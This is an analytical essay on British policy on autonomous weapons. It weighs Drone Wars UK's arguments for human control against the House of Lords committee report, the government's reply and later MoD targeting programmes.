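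Hawley did not want to abolish automatic air defence either. A large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on approving every shot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of those engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, or more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. The Board thought a largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for such crowded skies, and it recommended more operator control. So an automatic setting can be necessary in one battle and reckless in another. This is awkward for Burt, because it is close to the MoD's case for a standard that varies with context.

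All five accidents involved air defences whose first versions date from the 1970s and 1980s, so only some of their lessons clearly apply to newer AI software that recommends targets on the ground. An analyst reviewing a list of buildings may have much more time than a Patriot crew, if commanders allow it. But a long run of correct recommendations could still make the analyst complacent, and the analyst needs an independent way to check them.

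Yasmin Afina of the think tank Chatham House told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee about one remedy, a pop-up that a company had added to the targeting software it was developing. The pop-up freezes the process until the operator states whether the target is lawful. The forced pause would have helped over Kuwait, but the pop-up gives the operator no new information, and someone who has clicked "yes" many times may stop reading it.

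### The argument from dignity

Burt also argued that a machine that decides to kill reduces its victim to a mere object, "not even worthy of the recognition" due to a living being with dignity and rights. If this is right, delegating the decision is wrong even when the weapon never misses its target or mistakes a civilian for a soldier. Burt worried too about what tolerating such killing would do to a society.

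The submission mixes this moral objection with complaints about performance, for example that machines cannot deal with ambiguity or imagine consequences. Better machines might overcome some of those failings, but the moral objection would remain.

Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the dignity argument was "highly contested". One difficulty is that older weapons also kill people without anyone considering them as individuals, as when a gunner shells a trench from miles away. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner at least decided to attack those people in that place, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon leaves the choice of victim to a sensor. That difference is real but one of degree, since the user still decides where to send the weapon and what it should look for.

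Burt held that humans must make life-and-death decisions "always as a matter of principle". If a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would, this principle implies accepting the extra deaths. The submission does not state this implication, and many people who also dislike killing by machine would probably hesitate to accept it.

### Control or involvement?

The committee's report asked the government to ensure human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life. The MoD preferred "context-appropriate human involvement", but it had already said, in a passage Watts quotes, that it opposed systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Both standards therefore cover design and testing as well as use. They differ mainly in that the committee asked for "control" rather than "involvement".

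Boulanin told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that some governments avoid the word "control" because they fear others will read it as active control of the weapon at all times. The law does not require such control, and it might sometimes lead to civilian deaths. Humans can also be involved in other ways, such as restricting the types of target, shortening the operation or fencing off an area. How much human involvement a lawful attack needs depends on how predictable the weapon and its surroundings are. Bode and Watts accept that these measures matter but deny that they can make up for an operator who cannot judge the particular attack.

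Suppose the army places an air defence battery near a busy airport in wartime. Officers limit it to a sector of the sky and to objects that move like ballistic missiles. They test it and train a crew, who have a few seconds to cancel a launch. The MoD could call this context-appropriate, since the missiles would arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The battery would fail Burt's test if the crew could not find out in those seconds whether a track was a missile or, as with the F-18, a false signal with a friendly aircraft nearby. The MoD might answer that the airliners are part of the context and that the settings should therefore be stricter, but its standard does not require it to reach that conclusion.

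### A perfectly tested weapon, and a jammed one

Lord Houghton asked Charles Ovink about a fully autonomous system that had passed every test. The question is useful because it sets aside the objection that such systems make mistakes. Drone Wars UK complained that the question was loaded. That is reasonable as a comment on how likely such a system is, since Ovink had told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that there may be no proven way to test systems that can behave differently when the same test is repeated. But the complaint does not answer Houghton's question, which assumes that the system has passed.

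The rest of the exchange was about accountability. Lord Houghton told Ovink that the accountable human would be the minister who had agreed to delegate the decision to the machine. Ministers authorise lethal force all the time. Ovink accepted that the minister would be legally responsible, but asked how far ministers could be held to account for machine behaviour they could not reasonably have foreseen. Lord Houghton was "tempted to observe" that humans are probably just as liable to get it wrong.

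Lord Houghton had the stronger argument on accountability, at least for a system as well understood as the one he described, because the law can identify a responsible minister. But this does not give the minister control in Burt's sense, since someone who signed an authorisation months earlier knows nothing about the situation in which the weapon strikes. If the weapon really is that reliable, though, preventing mistakes is no longer a reason to require such knowledge. The only reason left is the dignity argument, which is more disputed than the argument about mistakes.

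Earl Attlee's objection about jamming is a problem for the oversight condition, because nobody can supervise a drone that has lost its radio link. Burt did not say whether oversight has to be live. If it does, the rule would also forbid missiles that search for a target after launch, some of which the group Article 36 would allow. If it does not, a commander could meet the condition in advance by limiting where and for how long the drone may search. Boulanin gave the example of a weapon that loiters for ten minutes instead of three hours.

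Burt offered no exception for desperate circumstances. But armies do not always want full autonomy. Boulanin told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that the first loitering munitions were designed to be "fire and forget", and that newer versions let an operator steer them or call off the attack. Jamming prevents the operator from doing either.

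## How did Drone Wars UK judge the Lords' report and the government's reply?

Burt wanted British policy to change whether or not states agreed on a treaty. The MoD's Defence AI Strategy aimed to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and Burt objected that it promised ethical safeguards only if they didn't hold up development. Burt concluded that the MoD thought it had "ticked a box" and would use its ethical principles as a "fig-leaf" to win over industry and universities. Burt also argued that AI was still too unreliable for driverless cars, let alone for weapons. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, which weakens that argument, although they don't face an enemy trying to deceive their software.

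The committee agreed that the MoD had not lived up to its slogan of "ambitious, safe, responsible", but it did not share Burt's doubt that Britain needed such weapons. It thought AI could make weapons faster and more accurate and might reduce casualties, and it asked ministers to fund the research. It also warned against a "sole-ownership fallacy", the assumption that only one's own side will have autonomous weapons. The strategy had used the worry that others would have them too to justify military AI, an argument Burt rejected. The committee took that worry as a reason for Britain to protect its own systems better.

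Burt had asked for a stricter safety test than "as low as reasonably practicable". The committee did not mention that test in any of its recommendations. It wanted the MoD to set standards for testing and to compare autonomous weapons with the "operation and fallibility" of human-operated ones. A weapon that made somewhat fewer mistakes than soldiers might do well in that comparison and still fail the precautionary standard Burt wanted for new systems.

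The table compares Burt's five proposed reforms with the nearest recommendations, which the UK Government reprinted in its reply.

| Burt's proposal | Nearest recommendation | Ministers' reply |
|---|---|---|
| An AI Act with no military exemption | Apply to defence the principles of the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety that 28 countries signed in November 2023 | The MoD's principles already match it, but ministers would consider applying it "more explicitly" |
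| An independent regulator that covers the armed forces | An independent committee to overhaul AI procurement, and regular independent audits | Ministers would "examine options", possibly including an independent body |
| A commitment to meaningful human control and to a treaty | Human control at every stage, and an "effective international instrument" | Yes to control, through "context-appropriate human involvement". Existing law is effective |
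| Tighter export controls and no arms sales to governments with poor human rights records | Limit the spread of technologies from which others could build AWS | Ministers would work through existing export controls |
| A "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists | Train the operators of AWS in the system's limits and in the law | Agreed, and the MoD would explore licensing operators |

Of Drone Wars UK's proposals, the committee clearly took up only human control and, less firmly, an international agreement. Burt had wanted an Act and a regulator, but the committee relied on publicity and Parliament. It told ministers to give select committees enough time and information, and to publish the ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes. Select committees can embarrass ministers but have no power to stop the MoD from fielding a weapon. Burt had asked for a regulator with "real teeth"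 because the MoD's internal regulators were not independent and worked to lower standards than civilian ones.

Where the committee and Burt agreed, other witnesses had often asked for the same things. The committee does not name any submission in its conclusions and recommendations, so this agreement is not evidence that Burt persuaded its members.

### A road map from the establishment?

Drone Wars UK published its assessment on 4 December 2023, three days after the report. It called the inquiry thorough and welcomed the demand for human control at every stage. It also welcomed the finding that the MoD was less transparent than it claimed, and the proposals to open up the ethics panel and widen its remit, which Drone Wars UK had long wanted. It drew attention to the committee's call for Britain to lead efforts to ban AI from nuclear command, control and communications. Burt's submission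 had not mentioned nuclear weapons.

Alongside its praise, Drone Wars UK said the committee's members all came from "the core of the UK's political and military establishment" and that some had struggled to understand the technology. It thought such a committee was never likely to oppose new weapons, and that much of the report was a "road-map" for bringing AI into them and building public support.

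The description is broadly fair, though "all" is an exaggeration, since one member was a former Bishop of Coventry. Besides a former Defence Secretary, the members included Lord Hamilton, who had once been responsible for some MoD procurement, and Lord Houghton, a former head of the armed forces who advised three companies with an interest in military AI. Baroness Hodgson later thanked better-informed colleagues for being patient with members like her, which lends some support to the remark about technical knowledge.

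Several recommendations also fit the "road-map" label. The committee wanted better training data, faster procurement reform and a solution to the MoD's low pay for AI specialists. Army Technology, a trade publication that interviewed Lord Lisvane, likewise summarised the report as advising the government to seek public support for wider use of AWS. The committee's own phrase was "democratic endorsement", which leaves open the possibility that the public will reject the weapons, but no recommendation covers what ministers should do in that case.

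### Did the committee call for a treaty?

Drone Wars UK overstated the position of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee when it wrote that the committee had taken "an unequivocal position in support of an international treaty". The committee called for swift agreement on an "effective international instrument" and said that states should prohibit systems that do not comply with IHL. But its summary said the outcome could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures clarifying existing law. The committee noted that each approach had advocates and did not choose between them. It also did not recommend a ban on weapons that target people, which is one of the campaign's main demands.

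Burt was more careful in Computer Weekly's *Lords committee urges caution on UK use of autonomous weapons*, using "unequivocally" only about human control, where it fits, and quoting "effective international instrument" accurately. Burt separately urged the government to support a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

At least one member doubted even the committee's weaker wording. Lord Hamilton told the Lords in April 2024 that he was less keen on this part than he should be, "having signed up to the committee report". He was certain that attempts to tighten IHL would achieve nothing.

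Drone Wars UK also suggested that pressure from the committee "may well have been an influence" on Britain's support for the UN resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The committee's report came out on 1 December, too late to have had any influence, but the hearings could have. Campaigners tried to use them. In *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, Article 36 urged the government to commit itself to the resolution, shortly before the procurement minister appeared on 7 September. This was the only session at which the committee could question a member of the government.

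But Britain had other reasons to support the resolution. In May, it had already joined 51 other states in stating that IHL automatically prohibits some weapons. The resolution also required little of Britain, since it mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them. When ministers later listed their diplomatic efforts for the committee, they left the resolution out. The committee may have influenced the vote, but Drone Wars UK offered no evidence beyond the timing.

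### What ministers accepted and refused

Drone Wars UK predicted that the committee members' credibility in political and military circles would make it "difficult for the government to side-step their recommendations". Ministers replied on 21 February 2024 and side-stepped several recommendations, often by agreeing with them. For example, they "entirely" agreed that Britain should lead in setting responsible standards, but then listed what the MoD was already doing. They ended by saying that "Proceed with caution" was already the MoD's approach.

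Some of the government's agreement was substantive. The MoD promised to publish the minutes of the ethics panel's six meetings, along with the panel's membership and terms of reference. It also promised guidance for all the armed forces, "Dependable AI in Defence", which would set out who was accountable for an AI system and what procedures they had to follow.

On other recommendations, ministers accepted the aim without committing to what the committee asked for. The committee wanted annual figures for defence spending on AI. Ministers said they favoured transparency, but that separating the cost of AI from the cost of a larger system was like pricing the AI in a smartphone. They promised that humans would keep "political control" of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI", but did not agree to ban AI in nuclear command, so AI could still interpret warnings or advise the people in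 control. The committee had also asked for public engagement on AWS, and ministers answered that defence does not usually consult the public at large.

In its reply, the government openly rejected an official definition of autonomous weapon systems (AWS) but did not directly answer the call for an international instrument. The Earl of Minto explicitly rejected that call in the Lords two months later.

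### "A public relations document"

On 28 February, Drone Wars UK welcomed the promised guidance, which it had long asked for, and the MoD's acceptance that it needed to adapt its weapons reviews and retest systems when the conditions of their use changed. But it dismissed the government's reply as a whole as "a public relations document", written to sell existing policy to the media and the public, and saw "no intention whatsoever to change course".

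Drone Wars UK's best argument was that Britain was supporting Israel's war effort in Gaza instead of holding Israel to account. The media had widely reported that Israel was using machine learning to identify targets there. Ministers had said they were working with allies to ensure that any illegal or unethical use of military AI was "identified, attributed and held to account", and in the same document they listed Israel as a fellow member of a partnership on military AI.

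Peers also raised Gaza. Lord Lisvane said the reports showed how urgent an international agreement was, and Lord Clement-Jones asked how the government assessed AI targeting systems under IHL. Minto said there was no time to answer Clement-Jones's questions on international law and promised to write to him.

Other parts of the post were less fair. Drone Wars UK claimed that Britain had "clearly made no effort" to engage with states that held different views, although ministers had cited their work in the UN expert group, where Russia and China also take part. It also claimed that the MoD listened only to experts who largely supported it, but its own 2023 headline had reported an expert from the MoD's ethics panel telling the Lords that "More should be done". The February post did not mention the promise to publish the panel's papers, although Drone Wars UK had praised the committee for demanding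 their publication.

### Two cheers in the Lords

In the debate of 19 April 2024, according to Hansard, Lord Lisvane gave the government "Two cheers so far". He welcomed six points, including the commitment to human accountability, the possible licensing of operators and the review of the ethics panel. He regretted that ministers had refused a definition, had not committed to an international instrument or a nuclear ban, and had not explained how Parliament would hold them to account. He thought the reply was "of constructive intent". His assessment is fairer than Drone Wars UK's because he separated real concessions from restated policy, but he had much the same complaints about the definition and the treaty.

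Lord Mitchell, another member, was closer in tone to Drone Wars UK. He called the reply "tepid and, on occasion, wrong" and complained that ministers had ignored his request for a formal mechanism to keep the report up to date. To show why it needed one, he pointed out that the report had mentioned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, only in a single footnote and had overlooked Anduril, an American company whose AI weapons were already in use in Ukraine.

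Lord Houghton was more critical of the witnesses than of the government. He described some as "technical doom-mongers" and said others seemed to "earn their living" by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into an ethical puzzle. He did not name anyone, and Drone Wars UK had not testified, but the second description could easily include a campaign group. That description is not evidence for or against the campaigners' arguments. Houghton thought the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding, but he also asked Minto to ensure that "undue caution" would not inhibit progress. Lord Hamilton was relieved that the committee had not been "Luddite".

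This casts some doubt on the prediction that the members' credibility would constrain ministers. Lord Browne, the former Defence Secretary, pressed for a definition and did not get one. The former head of the armed forces used his authority to ask for less caution. Peers outside the committee were also divided. Lord Holmes said it was "time to legislate" on AI, while Lord Stevens of Birmingham wanted the Royal Navy to "proceed with speed" and opposed the recommendation on spending figures.

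### What happened to the promises?

The MoD published the first part of "Dependable AI in Defence" in November 2024, several months later than it had told the committee. It published the ethics panel's papers sooner, which improved transparency. Minto said they were already online at the time of the April debate. But Drone Wars UK reported in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* (2026) that the MoD had replaced the panel that year with an AI Expert Advisory Group, and remarked that the MoD apparently preferred experts to ethics. The new name does not prove that the group will neglect ethics, but the panel whose remit the committee wanted to widen no longer exists.

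Minto told the Lords that the MoD had spent more than £54 million on AI research in the previous financial year and £115 million over three years. He also estimated about £400 million for AI in activities outside pure research. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that the Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 set aside over £5 billion for military AI over four years. The MoD can therefore give a figure for AI when it announces an investment, but a planned total does not provide the annual record of spending that the committee wanted or show what the MoD counts as AI.

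Parliament did not keep pressing the government on ethics either. According to its report, the Commons Defence Committee decided not to duplicate the Lords' work when it studied military AI, and focused on Britain's ability to develop and deploy the technology.

Labour, which had questioned ministers from the opposition benches in April 2024, won power that summer and expanded military AI further. Its 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the review, later told MPs that the web would collect data from satellites, drones, ships, phones and other sources into a secure cloud managed by AI under human supervision. It would then help commanders rank targets and assign them to weapons. Barrons said he preferred the name "digital kill web". The 2026 plan raised the web's funding to £1.8 billion up to 2030.

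The review also contained a version of the argument that Burt had attacked in 2023. Matthew Croft, a postgraduate student writing for Drone Wars UK, quoted its warning that Britain's competitors "are unlikely to adhere to common ethical standards". Croft took this as a sign that the government was putting speed before scrutiny. Better evidence of this is a new £100 million MoD taskforce for the rapid development of AI, which has, according to Drone Wars UK, "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls". Burt had wanted tighter controls for new systems, but ministers loosened some, although the exemptions do not necessarily cover safety tests or weapons reviews.

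If a person approves each strike, the Digital Targeting Web is probably not an autonomous weapon system, even under Burt's broad definition. A treaty on such weapons might therefore not apply to it. Burt's proposed regulator would still oversee it, because the regulator's authority would cover every military use of AI. The domestic reforms that the committee did not take up have become more relevant as the MoD has invested more in targeting software.

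In 2026 Drone Wars UK began *Killing by Code*, a series of briefings about the companies behind military AI. With the first briefing, on Palantir, it published a list of 26 MoD programmes and the current state of each. It believes that nobody had published such a list before. The list is useful, and the MoD could have produced it itself, but Drone Wars UK admits that it almost certainly omits classified programmes.

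Drone Wars UK's main example of the danger is now a US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, which killed at least 157 people, most of them children, on 28 February 2026. The school stood on land that once belonged to a neighbouring military site. US forces were using Maven, a targeting system built by Palantir. Officials told Bloomberg that planners had reassessed more than a thousand potential targets in days instead of weeks or months, and that some staff had expected Maven to flag out-of-date intelligence. If the officials are right, people approved the strike without understanding what their software would check, the kind of failure Burt's definition of human control is meant to exclude. But old data and haste could have led to the same mistake without AI.

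Drone Wars UK also pointed to a Financial Times headline from the summer of 2026, "UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval". According to the headline, the military was only considering this change. But the MoD might be able to make it without abandoning its stated policy, because "context-appropriate human involvement" does not always require anyone to approve the strike itself.
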